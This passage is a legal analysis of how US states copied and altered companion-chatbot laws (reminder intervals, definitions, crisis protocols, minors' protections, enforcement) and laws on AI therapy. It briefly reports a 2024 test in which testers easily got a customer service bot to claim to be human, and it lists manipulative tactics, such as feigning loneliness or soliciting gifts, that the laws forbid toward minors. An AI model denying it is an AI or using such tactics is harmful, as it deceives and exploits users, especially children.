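The table shows the timed reminders in the twelve companion laws, with California's rule as it stands until the end of 2026. The entries for New York, California and Georgia are based on the statutes, and the rest are based on Gluck and Fryc's tracker.

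| State | Interval | Audience | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 3 hours | Everyone | Not human |
| California | 3 hours | Known minors | Not human, take a break |
| Colorado | 3 hours | Everyone | Not human |
| Connecticut | 3 hours, 1 hour for minors | Everyone | Not human |
| Georgia | 3 hours, 1 hour for minors | Everyone | Not human |
| Hawaii | 1 hour | Minors | Probably not human, take a break |
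| Idaho | 3 hours | Minors | Not human |
| Iowa | 3 hours | Everyone | Not human |
| Nebraska | 3 hours | Minors | Not human |
| Oregon | 3 hours | Minors | Take a break |
| Rhode Island | 3 hours | Everyone | Not human |
| Washington | 3 hours, 1 hour for minors | Everyone | Not human |

MultiState gives the same intervals for every state on its June list except Georgia, where it mentions only the three-hour rule. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* requires the notice every three hours for users in general, and every hour if the operator knows or should have known that the user is a minor, or if the chatbot is aimed at minors. The trackers also differ on Oregon. Gluck and Fryc record its timed reminder as a suggestion to take a break, while MultiState describes all the reminders as notices about AI. Gluck and Fryc use the same code for Hawaii as for California, so Hawaii's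 hourly reminder probably covers both breaks and AI.

A teenager who chats for three and a half hours without stopping sees a notice at the start, then one reminder in New York or three in Georgia.

Georgia's drafts show that legislators changed the rule deliberately. An earlier version of the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 540* protected only minors with accounts and let the operator either display a constant disclaimer or give a notice at the start of each session and every three hours. A later substitute shortened the interval to one hour for minors. The final version applied the notice to all users and no longer offered the constant disclaimer as an option.

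The vocabulary changed along with the rule. The earlier draft regulated a "conversational AI service", the term used in the Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska laws, while the final act regulates an "AI companion chatbot". One clause near the end of the act still refers to the developer of a "conversational AI service", a term the act never defines. This is good evidence that the drafters combined two texts.

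Hawaii is the only one of the twelve states without a three-hour rule. Governor Josh Green signed SB 3001, the *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), on July 14, 2026. Another Hawaii bill, HB 1782, would have required a three-hour reminder for minors, but it stalled after passing at least one chamber. Legislators therefore considered both the three-hour interval and the shorter one in SB 3001. The bills also differed in other ways, so the outcome doesn't prove that anyone preferred the shorter interval.

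### Copied interval, altered audience

Gluck and Fryc's tracker, which mostly covers bills that passed at least one chamber, lists 21 bills and laws that set a specific interval for reminders. Seventeen use three hours for at least some users. One of these is the KIDS Act, a federal bill that passed the House of Representatives. The other four are Hawaii's law and three bills that died: one in Oklahoma with reminders every 30 minutes for minors, one in Maryland with hourly notices for everyone, and one in Utah with hourly suggestions that minors take a break.

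If drafters had each chosen an interval independently, a few would surely have picked two hours or four. Some form of copying is by far the best explanation.

The number alone does not show whom they copied. Who receives the reminder is a slightly better clue. Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island require telling all users that the chatbot is not human, as New York does, while Oregon's break reminder for minors looks like California's. Idaho and Nebraska fit neither pattern, because they limit the timed reminder to minors, as California does, but do not require it to suggest a break.

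The hourly rules for minors are deliberate changes, but the four states may not all have decided on them independently. Washington enacted its version in March 2026. Orrick's April 29 list includes that law but none from Connecticut, Georgia or Hawaii, so those three could have taken the hourly rule from Washington. A deliberate change also doesn't amount to policy learning. Someone evidently thought three hours was too long for a child, but Georgia's drafts give no reason for the change. Only two of the existing reminder rules were in force that spring, and research on whether reminders work at all wouldn't establish how often to give them.

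Some of the newer laws also restrict what the chatbot may say, since a notice is of limited use if the chatbot contradicts it. The Assembly analysis of SB 243 describes a 2024 test in which a customer service bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but testers easily got it to claim to be human. Georgia's law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling minors that it is a person or denying the required notice. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, New York's S 9051 has a similar rule for minors.

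California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, repeals SB 243's special duties toward known minors (CalMatters, 2026), including the three-hour reminder, and limits use instead. From July 1, 2027, a child's session with a companion chatbot ends after one hour by default, and the daily total is two hours. Only a parent can change these settings (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Children must still get a notice that they are dealing with AI, "reinforced periodically during extended interactions". The first version of SB 243, from January 2025, also used the word "periodically".

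California made this change before the three-hour rules in nine other states took effect. The change may also leave California with no timed reminder for minors in the first half of 2027. The section that repeals the old reminder has no start date, and California laws normally take effect on the January 1 after they are signed.

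## Companion chatbot rules: definitions, crisis protocols and minors

A reminder interval is a single number, so a drafter can copy it without copying anything else. Drafters have more choices to make in the other parts of a companion law, which are the definition of the product, the exemptions, the crisis protocol, the rules for minors, the knowledge standard (how sure an operator must be that a user is a minor) and the enforcement clause. Drafts and final texts from New York, California, Washington, Oregon and Connecticut show that the later states took these parts from several earlier texts at once, including a California bill that the governor had vetoed.

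### Two families of definition

New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), covers a chatbot only if it retains information from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction, asks unprompted "emotion-based questions", and sustains an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user. The New York State Assembly's text of Assemblymember Vanel's March 2025 bill was looser because it did not require the chatbot's questions to be unprompted or emotional.

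The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The definition covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this definition capability-based and New York's behavior-based. Both require some kind of relationship with the user.

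The broader family, which has no such requirement, covers any AI that communicates in natural language and "simulates human conversation and interaction through text, audio or video", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026). Tobey and colleagues place Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in this family.

Connecticut does not belong with the states that use the broader wording, which leaves four. Its enacted text, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), covers AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The wording in DLA Piper's alert probably comes from the committee version of early April. The state senate amended the companion provisions on April 21, and the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), dated the next day, already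 uses the relationship-based definition.

### Washington and Oregon trade places

Washington and Oregon each began with one of the 2025 definitions and finished with the other.

Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, requested his state's bill, and its sponsors filed it on December 31, 2025. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025) used New York's definition, with the clause on retaining information almost unchanged. Its rule on notifying users used California's test of whether a reasonable person would be misled. The committee's substitute still began the definition as New York's law does, but the version the full House passed began it as California's does, so the change probably happened on the House floor.

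The final text of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) follows California's definition but leaves out the phrase about social needs. That phrase seems more likely to narrow California's law than to widen it, because the text joins it to the others with "and", making it one more condition a chatbot has to meet. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, suggests instead that the phrase may widen the law.

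The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) originally covered software that could do any one of four things. One was to mimic social interaction "capable of meeting some users' social needs", which resembles California's wording. Another was to generate output that can influence a person's behavior or "a physical or virtual environment", which nearly all AI software can do. The enacted version uses New York's three-part test instead.

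Oregon's drafters probably took that test from New York's statute rather than Washington's first draft. Oregon's and New York's definitions both mention algorithms that recognize emotion, and relationships that are platonic, intimate or romantic. The definition in Washington's draft mentions neither. Oregon's drafters rephrased nearly every line, so a search for shared four-word sequences would have missed much of the borrowing.

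Oregon lengthened its reminder interval for minors from one hour to three, while Washington shortened its interval from three hours to one. Neither state's texts include a reason for any of these changes. Together, the changes made Washington's law cover more products by the end of the session, and Oregon's fewer.

### Three products under the definitions

The table applies the definitions to three invented products.

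| Product | New York, Oregon | California, Washington, Connecticut | Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant with memory | Depends on the questions it asks | Probably covered | Covered |
| Shop's help bot | Exempt | Usually exempt | Fits the definition, needs an exemption |

Every state definition of a companion chatbot covers an app that plays the user's boyfriend, remembers that she had a bad week and asks about it the next morning.

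The general assistant writes emails and fixes code, but it also remembers the user's job and his dog's name, and answers kindly when he says he is lonely. The broader wording clearly covers it; DLA Piper thought such a definition "appears to sweep in every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers". California's definition probably covers it too, because the assistant can keep up a human-like relationship whether or not its maker intended one.

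In New York, whether a general assistant counts as a companion depends on the questions it asks. An assistant that only responds to what the user asks fails the second part of the test, but one that ends a reply about moving house by asking how the user feels about leaving friends may meet it. New York also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and the maker of a general assistant could try to use that exemption. Oregon's exemption is harder to use because the software must operate "solely" for such purposes.

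AB 1064, a second California chatbot bill from 2025, borrowed New York's definition. The California Legislature's staff analysis, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), concludes that this definition extends to general-purpose chatbots that simulate sustained relationships, such as the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used.

The shop's help bot answers questions about returns. New York and California exempt it because it only handles customer service. The bot fits the broader definition because it simulates human conversation, so the shop has to rely on an exemption. According to Tobey and colleagues, all four states with the broader definition exempt chatbots used for business purposes. The result is usually the same, but the shop bears the risk that the exemption is narrower than it thought.

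Suppose the shop gives its bot a cheerful personality and a memory of each customer. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) warns in *A view from DC* that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty could easily come under Washington's law. The law exempts a customer service bot only if it does not "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions and generate outputs" likely to elicit an emotional response. It is unclear whether a bot loses the exemption by doing either or only by doing both. California's exemption for smart speakers, the likely source of the phrase, avoids this ambiguity by using "or".

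### The exemptions multiply

The March 2025 version of SB 243 exempted only customer service bots, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The enacted law exempts bots used only for customer service and other business purposes, video game bots that cannot talk about mental health or sex, and voice-controlled speakers that do not form relationships with their users.

Washington, Oregon and Connecticut kept all three exemptions. The video game exemption changed least, though Washington extended it to a "gaming system or application", and the same words appear in Connecticut's law. Washington added an exemption for narrow educational tools, and Oregon added one for software that supports patient care or financial services.

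Connecticut has both of these additions and three more exemptions, for seven in all. The three cover certain health care tools, narrow single-task tools, and companies that supply a model to another business without controlling how it reaches users. The single-task exemption excludes tools whose main function is to discuss mental health. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* therefore considers it narrower than similar exemptions in other states.

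No state in this group removed any of California's exemptions. A company that is exempt in one state has an obvious reason to ask for the same exemption in the next, while few people would attend a hearing to oppose an exemption for video games.

### The crisis protocol grows

Vanel's bill also contains the earliest known crisis protocol requirement. It covered three dangers that might come up in a conversation: suicide or self-harm, physical harm to others, and financial harm to others. New York's enacted law, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), kept only the first. It requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline.

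California's SB 243 seems to have gained its crisis protocol by amendment. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors (SB 243)* mentions reminders, limits on rewards and annual reports in the January 2025 version, but no protocol. The bill had one by March 28. Like Vanel's bill of March 13, it required a notification referring the user to "crisis service providers", with a suicide hotline and a crisis text line as examples. SB 243's three-hour reminder, which also matches Vanel's, was added between those dates. With two matching clauses, it is very unlikely that the bills arrived at them independently.

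All twelve companion chatbot laws now require a crisis protocol. Every state wanted one because of the deaths, and the early versions are similar because they share wording. Later states added to that wording.

| State | What the operator must detect | What must follow | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | Nothing |
| California | Suicidal ideation, suicide, self-harm | Referral; measures against harmful content | Its protocol |
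| Washington | The same dangers, plus eating disorders | Referral; measures against harmful content | Its protocol and the number of referrals |
| Oregon | Suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | Referral to 988 or a youth line; further intervention if the user continues | Its protocol and the number of referrals |
| Connecticut | Clear risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence | Referral to 988; a second referral if the user continues | Its protocol |

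Unlike the earlier New York and California laws, Washington's treats eating disorders as a form of self-harm. Gluck points out a practical problem with this approach, which is that operators have to distinguish harmful talk from ordinary questions about health. A request for a 1,200-calorie meal plan could be either. AB 1064 had included disordered eating among the behaviors that a chatbot must not encourage in children, so the idea predated Washington's bill.

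Oregon's main addition covers users who keep talking about suicide after getting a referral. The operator must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does next, but the law doesn't define these practices or explain what further intervention means. Oregon's first draft required the chatbot to interrupt such a conversation immediately. That rule would have been easier to check, but it could have cut off a person in the middle of asking for help.

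Connecticut uses Oregon's clinical phrase but requires only a second referral. It also restored coverage of harm to others, which New York had dropped, but only for imminent physical violence. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado's and Georgia's laws also require escalation when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis.

The phrase "evidence-based methods" has also spread. California and Hawaii require such methods for measuring suicidal ideation, and Oregon and Connecticut apply the phrase to detection. None of the texts specifies a method that would qualify. The phrase requires operators to rely on evidence, but it doesn't show that legislators knew from evidence how well crisis protocols work.

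California's requirement to report to a state office has spread less widely. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made. Oregon's first draft required similar reports to the Oregon Health Authority, but the final versions in both Oregon and Washington let operators post the figures on their own websites. New York and Connecticut do not require a count, so the laws will produce few comparable figures on how often chatbots make referrals.

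### Rules for minors

New York's 2025 law had no special rules for minors, but California's SB 243 introduced a few. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI, give timed reminders, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to have sex. The last requirement does not clearly cover erotic text that doesn't tell the minor to have sex.

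The later states went further than California. Washington's law covers "sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue", and Connecticut's covers any romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction. Oregon's law is similar to California's on sexual images but adds limits on simulated romance, including role-play of relationships between adults and minors.

Washington and Oregon also restricted how chatbots may keep minors talking. An early version of California's SB 243 would have barred chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. California dropped that clause before passing the bill, but Oregon's law includes a similar rule that bars chatbots from using rewards or affirmations to maximize the time a minor spends with them.

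Both states forbid a chatbot to act lonely or abandoned when a minor tries to leave. The first drafts of both bills had this rule, and both listed the same triggers in the same order, starting with the user's "indication of a desire to end a conversation", then reducing time and deleting the account. New York's and California's laws have no such rule. The shared wording suggests that one state's drafters saw the other's text before either bill passed, or that both used a third text.

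Washington's first draft listed three manipulative techniques, and its final law lists eight. Connecticut's law lists the same eight in the same order, from prompting the user to return for emotional support to soliciting gifts that will supposedly save the relationship. Eight items can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so two drafters working separately would almost certainly have chosen different orders.

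### How sure an operator must be

A rule for minors has little effect if the operator can avoid finding out who is a minor. California's duties toward minors apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. Washington kept that standard and also covered chatbots "directed to minors", but did not define the term. Oregon's duties toward minors begin when the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is a minor, and Connecticut has the same standard.

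Suppose a user of a general assistant never gives her age but often mentions eighth-grade algebra and asks how to get around her mother's phone rules. In California, the operator could argue that it did not know she was a child. In Washington, it could add that the assistant was not directed to minors. In Oregon and Connecticut, her messages would probably be enough for the rules for minors to apply.

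Connecticut's law also protects an operator that had reason to believe the user was an adult. If the same girl had entered an adult's birth date when she signed up, the operator would have reason to believe both that she was a minor and that she was an adult. Read literally, the law would then impose the duty and also excuse the operator for not meeting it.

Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado and Georgia both require operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating users' ages, although in Georgia the duty depends on the risk that minors will reach sexually explicit features. Almost every state that took up California's approach therefore changed the knowledge standard, and each change made it harder for operators to defend themselves by saying they didn't know a user was a minor.

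### A vetoed test in Connecticut

AB 1064 would have gone much further than any of these laws. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored it. It would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of behaviors such as encouraging self-harm, offering unsupervised therapy, engaging in erotic interactions and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of facts or safety.

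The test concerns what a chatbot could do, however rarely. If a chatbot encouraged disordered eating in one of every 100,000 conversations with children, that failure would be foreseeable, so the operator could not legally offer it to anyone under 18, even with excellent safeguards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and its allies argued that no general-purpose model could pass such a test. They also objected to the rule on validation, asking what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real.

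The assembly passed the bill 60 to 8 and the senate passed it 31 to 6. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, warning that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He had recently signed SB 243, and he promised to work on another bill in 2026. The legislature passed SB 1119 that year.

An earlier version of Connecticut's SB 5 contained almost the same test. As DLA Piper quotes it, operators could not offer a companion to a minor if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" any of eight behaviors.

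| Provision | AB 1064 | Earlier Connecticut text | Connecticut law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Chatbot "not foreseeably capable" of harm | Harm not "reasonably foreseeable" | Measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" |
| Self-harm, drugs, disordered eating | Included | Included | Included |
| Validation ahead of facts or safety | Included | Included | Replaced by a rule on excessive praise |
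| Maximizing engagement despite the other rules | Included | Included | Included, reworded |
| Private suits | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule on validation is the best evidence of a direct link. In the California analysis, a chatbot may not put a user's "beliefs, preferences, or desires" ahead of "factual accuracy" or the child's safety. The earlier Connecticut text has the same sequence of fourteen words around these phrases and differs only in referring to the user's safety. The rule is distinctive enough that two drafters are unlikely to have worded it the same way by chance. No document shows whether the borrowed text came from California's bill or from its sponsor, Common Sense Media, which works in more than one state.

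Connecticut's senate then removed the test. Operators there must now take measures against the listed behaviors, and the measures must "meet or exceed industry standards". The operator in the example could offer its chatbot as long as its safeguards met those standards, which the law does not name. Tobey and colleagues note that several organizations are developing voluntary standards. One is Common Sense Media, the group behind AB 1064, so it may yet influence how Connecticut's law works.

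DLA Piper's alert of May 7, six days after the final vote, describes the foreseeability test as part of the law, as do Tobey and colleagues in September. The official bill analysis may have added to the confusion because its summary still refers to companions "capable of" certain actions. AB 1064 influenced Connecticut's list of harms, but its central test did not become law there.

The records do not show why the senate retreated. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had threatened to veto a broad AI bill in 2025 because he feared it would harm innovation. Newsom's veto was a further warning. If these were the reasons, Connecticut's legislators had learned about the risk of a veto rather than how the test worked in practice, since no state had ever put it into effect.

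### Who can take an operator to court

Vanel's bill would have let people sue if a violation led to their injury or financial loss. New York replaced this with enforcement by the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

California, by contrast, lets injured users sue. SB 243 included this private right of action by March 2025 and kept it in the final version. Users can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees. Oregon adopted the same amount, and Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that the state's law does not provide for enforcement by the attorney general. Washington makes a violation an unfair or deceptive act under its general consumer protection law, which also allows private suits but without California's fixed minimum.

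The choice affects how much an operator could lose. Suppose a fault stops a chatbot's crisis referrals for 30 days and injures 1,000 users, with one violation for each user. California's minimum would be $1 million. New York's maximum for a single continuing violation would be $450,000, and the attorney general may decide not to sue. If only ten users were injured, California's minimum would fall to $10,000, while New York's maximum would stay the same.

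Connecticut again changed its bill during the session. The earlier text let users and parents sue, including for punitive damages, but only the attorney general can enforce the enacted law.

### What travelled intact

The clauses that changed least are the exemptions for video games and speaker devices, the basic crisis referral and some less important definitions. New York's definition of self-harm, "intentional self-injury with or without the intent to cause death", appears in Washington's and Connecticut's laws, differing by at most a comma. Legislators changed the clauses that decide which products a law covers, when an operator must treat someone as a child, and who can sue. Those clauses also cost companies the most, so bargaining is a likely reason for the changes.

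Connecticut's law combines more sources than the others. Its definition of a companion and its eight manipulative techniques match Washington's. The clinical phrase and the knowledge standard match Oregon's, the definitions of operator and user follow New York's, and much of the list of harms comes from AB 1064. Washington and Oregon had both passed their bills by March 11, 2026, almost six weeks before the amendment in Connecticut's senate, so Connecticut could have copied from them. The matches are strong evidence of copying, but not of following one leading state.

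Legislatures seldom explain why they copy a clause, but California's staff did for AB 1064, writing that it used New York's definition "to promote regulatory uniformity". Uniform definitions make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states. That is a sensible reason to copy, but it is unrelated to the results of New York's law, which was not yet in force. Washington's legislature similarly described risks to minors in the findings at the start of its law, but cited no results from New York or California.

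Party control is a fair guide to which definition a state chose. Three of the four laws that Republican governors signed (Idaho's, Iowa's and Nebraska's) use the broader definition, compared with only one of the eight that Democrats signed (Colorado's). If the four broader definitions were assigned to the twelve laws at random, at least three would fall in Republican-signed laws about 7 percent of the time. This suggests a link with party, but twelve laws are too few to establish one.

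Geography seems to fit even better, because all four states with the broader wording are inland and the other eight are on a coast. But this is a pattern noticed after seeing the list, and it has no obvious explanation. Idaho borders Washington and Oregon, yet shares its wording with Iowa. A common draft could have produced the same grouping, and NPR has reported that Google is drafting chatbot laws around the country.

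Of the five laws compared here in detail, only those in the three Pacific states let users sue. Democratic governors signed all five, so party cannot explain the difference, but influence between neighbors might. Private suits also did not divide Oregon's legislators along party lines. The bill passed 26 to 1 in the senate and 52 to 0 in the house, according to JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546* (2026).

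## Mental health chatbots: regulated in Utah, barred from therapy in Illinois and Nevada

Legislators in three states took up AI therapy within six weeks of each other in early 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) dates from January 28, the first draft of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) from February 7, and Nevada's AB 406 from March 11, according to the bill tracker Plural Policy. Utah permitted it and the other two prohibited it, without results from each other's laws to guide them. Utah's law took effect first, on May 7, less than a month before Nevada's governor signed AB 406.

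Later legislatures could compare the two designs. Four more states have since barred AI therapy, and none appears to have adopted Utah's approach.

### Utah's conditions

Utah's law covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a therapist. The law applies only if the operator claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. It exempts apps that only play scripted meditations and tools that only match users with human therapists.

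The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, after more than seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. Someone who opens the app every evening may see the notice only once.

HB 452 is stricter about data. Operators may not sell or share users' health information or anything users type, with a few exceptions, such as when a doctor requests health information with the user's consent. They also may not use what users type to choose or tailor ads, except ads for the chatbot itself. If a user writes that he can't sleep, the chatbot may suggest a particular licensed therapist, but the operator may not use that message to show him a mattress ad. The state can fine an operator up to $2,500 per violation.

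The most unusual part of the law gives chatbot operators a defense if a regulator accuses them of practicing therapy without a license. An operator can use it if it has filed a written safety policy with the state, followed that policy, and kept records of details such as the model and training data it used. The policy must describe fifteen procedures, including how licensed therapists take part in development and how the operator tests the chatbot to ensure it poses "no greater risk" to users than therapy with a licensed human would. The law doesn't explain how to measure either risk or require the state to approve the policy.

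Filing a policy is voluntary, but an operator that doesn't file one cannot use this defense against a charge of unlicensed practice. The defense does not apply to violations of the rules on notices, data and advertising.

Utah already had an Office of AI Policy, created in 2024, when it wrote this law. The office has four employees, one of them in charge of outreach to outside groups, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, a licensing body. The office's consultations are a plausible source for the long list of procedures, but HB 452 doesn't mention the office. The office has also published a 54-page letter of best practices for therapists who use AI. The letter is only advice, and HB 452 has no rules for therapists' use of AI.

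### The prohibitions in Illinois and Nevada

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health. It exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials not presented as therapy.

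The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars AI companies from offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a human provided it. It also bars them from claiming, or programming a chatbot to claim, that the chatbot can give such care or is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor.

The words "specifically programmed" probably exclude a general assistant that comforts a grieving user. Illinois's law has no such limit and uses the broad word "improve", so its reach is less certain.

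Illinois and Nevada both let therapists use AI for office work, but their limits differ. An Illinois therapist may have AI transcribe her sessions and write up her notes if the client has agreed in writing. Accepting an app's general terms of use does not count. AI may apparently also draft a treatment plan, as long as she reviews and approves it. She may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically or detect their emotions.

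Nevada lets therapists use AI only for administrative tasks, such as scheduling, billing and organizing session notes, and they must check AI-generated notes for accuracy. Writing a treatment plan probably doesn't count as an administrative task.

| | Utah HB 452 | Illinois HB 1806 | Nevada AB 406 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI therapy app | Legal, with conditions | Illegal | Illegal |
| AI help with a therapist's notes | No rule | Allowed, with consent if the session is recorded | Allowed, if the therapist checks them |
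| AI-drafted treatment plan | No rule | Apparently allowed, if the therapist approves it | Probably not allowed |
| Maximum fine per violation | $2,500 | $10,000 | $15,000 |

The Illinois fine applies to both companies and therapists, and the state licensing department sets it after a hearing. Nevada's fine applies to AI companies and to unlicensed people who pose as therapists. Licensed therapists who break Nevada's rules on using AI face discipline from their licensing board instead of a fine.

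Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to do a counselor's mental health work. Its education department must write a policy on AI for school counselors that includes a method for examining how accurate and effective the tools are. The Utah and Illinois laws don't require a state agency to find out whether AI works in this field.

### Three kinds of law in 2026

The table below sorts the mental health laws by their effect on AI products. The entries for Utah, Illinois, Nevada and Vermont come from the statutes, and the others come mostly from published summaries.

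| State and bill | In force | Type | Therapists' own use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | May 2025 | Permission with conditions | No rule |
| Nevada AB 406 | July 2025 | Prohibition and ban on claims | Administrative tasks |
| Illinois HB 1806 | August 2025 | Prohibition | Administrative tasks, notes and other support |
| Delaware HB 191 | April 2026 | Ban on licenses and titles | No rule |
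| Vermont H.816 | June 2026 | Prohibition with exceptions | Allowed, if the therapist reviews the services |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | July 2026 | Ban on claims | No rule |
| Maine LD 2082 | July 2026 | Prohibition | As in Illinois |
| Colorado HB 1195 | August 2026 | Prohibition | Administrative tasks |
| Rhode Island S 2197 | January 2027 | Prohibition | No independent decisions, patient consent |

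Six states therefore prohibit AI therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also counts Tennessee, but that state's law only restricts what companies claim. The law, which is less than a page long, forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system to represent that it "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (LexBlog, 2026). A company could offer Tennesseans an app that talks them through panic attacks as long as it made no such claim. The law also lets private parties sue over violations.

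Tobey and colleagues include Delaware among the states with mental health laws, but the closest match seems to be the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191*, which prevents AI from holding a nursing license. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the law also covers physicians and physician assistants, but not therapists, and stops AI from using any of the covered professional titles.

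Maine's law closely resembles Illinois's. According to Orrick's summary, it makes the therapist assume "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use" associated with the AI, a phrase that also appears in the Illinois act. Both laws also use the categories of "administrative" and "supplementary" support and require consent for recorded sessions. Rhode Island's law, as summarized in Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), has the same basic structure. It forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it, and it limits what that professional may leave to AI.

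### Bans on claims enter the companion laws

A ban on claiming to be a therapist is easy to add to a companion law because the drafter doesn't have to define therapy, and it places little burden on honest companies. Nebraska's LB 525 forbids a conversational AI service to represent itself as designed to provide "professional mental or behavioral health care", according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. Nevada's AB 406 uses the same phrase for the care that AI may not claim to provide. This suggests that the wording came from Nevada's law, though Nebraska could also have taken it from a draft that circulated among several states. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reported in April 2026 that Idaho enacted a similar ban in the same week as Tennessee.

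Colorado's companion law goes further by also restricting claims about other licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys, Tobey and colleagues note. A general assistant that tells a Coloradan it is a lawyer could violate this law. A separate Colorado law, HB 1195, covers therapy, and an app that offers therapy would violate it even if the app never claimed to be a therapist.

### Social workers, licensing boards and Vermont's bill

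Professional associations did much to spread the prohibition. The National Association of Social Workers (NASW) has chapters across the country, and NASW Nevada Chapter's *AI regulation in Nevada* claims that the chapter "led the charge" for AB 406. It thanks members for helping to draft the bill and for paying the dues that funded the lobbying. The chapter has reason to exaggerate its role when writing to its own members, but it also names its lobbyist and thanks the bill's sponsor, which makes a substantial role credible.

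Vermont's published drafts and testimony show in more detail how the prohibition spread. As introduced, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) followed Illinois's law, with the same two categories of support, similar exemptions for religious counseling and peer support, and a rule against using AI to detect emotions. The House later dropped the emotion-detection rule.

In April the Vermont chapter of NASW offered a shorter replacement, *Proposed Amendment to H.816* (NASW Vermont Chapter, 2026). Its purpose clause is identical to the one in the enacted law, *No. 156* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026). The chapter's draft also gave five examples of therapeutic communication, from conversations meant to understand a client to feedback meant to promote growth. Illinois's law and Vermont's enacted law list the same five in the same order. The introduced bill had no such list, so Vermont's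 almost certainly came from Illinois through the social workers' draft. The chapter's director had cited the Illinois law in testimony a month earlier (Currier, 2026).

This route combines two of the four explanations. An outside group supplied the draft, and the group had itself borrowed from another state.

Vermont borrowed its definition of AI. At a committee meeting on March 11, the legislature's lawyer read out an email from another committee that described California's definitions as "generally being copied across states as the national standard", according to a transcript published by Golden Dome VT (2026). One member used an AI system to look up the background during the discussion. The final law uses the definition that the lawyer read out. This is almost pure emulation, although the committee also wanted, for practical reasons, to keep Vermont's own AI bills consistent.

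Licensing officials mostly supported the bans. In Maine, deputy commissioner Lunner testified in favor of LD 2082 on behalf of the state's licensing department and its boards of medicine and nursing. Mario Treto Jr., the head of Illinois's licensing department, welcomed HB 1806 and warned of "computer programs that pull information from all corners of the internet" (quoted in Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*).

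Hibbert and Colin (2026), who lead Vermont's licensing office, were less enthusiastic. They said existing law arguably already prevented unlicensed people from practicing with AI and therapists from misusing it. They proposed short rules for all the professions they regulate, which number more than 50. More detailed protections could follow by regulation within three years, giving the office time to study other states' rules.

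### Objections that changed Vermont's law

The professions disagreed about the bill. Barnett (2026), testifying for Vermont's psychologists, objected that it treated unregulated chatbots and clinically validated digital treatments alike. Barnard (2026), representing the state's doctors, supported a ban on autonomous therapy chatbots but warned that the bill would have wider effects.

The most specific objections came from New Hampshire, where some psychologists also treat patients in Vermont. Wolter (2026), writing for their association, asked who would be responsible if a psychologist prescribed Sleepio Rx, a digital treatment for insomnia, and it malfunctioned. She also said hospitals might switch off software that alerts staff to a possible suicide risk while they worked out whether the law allowed it.

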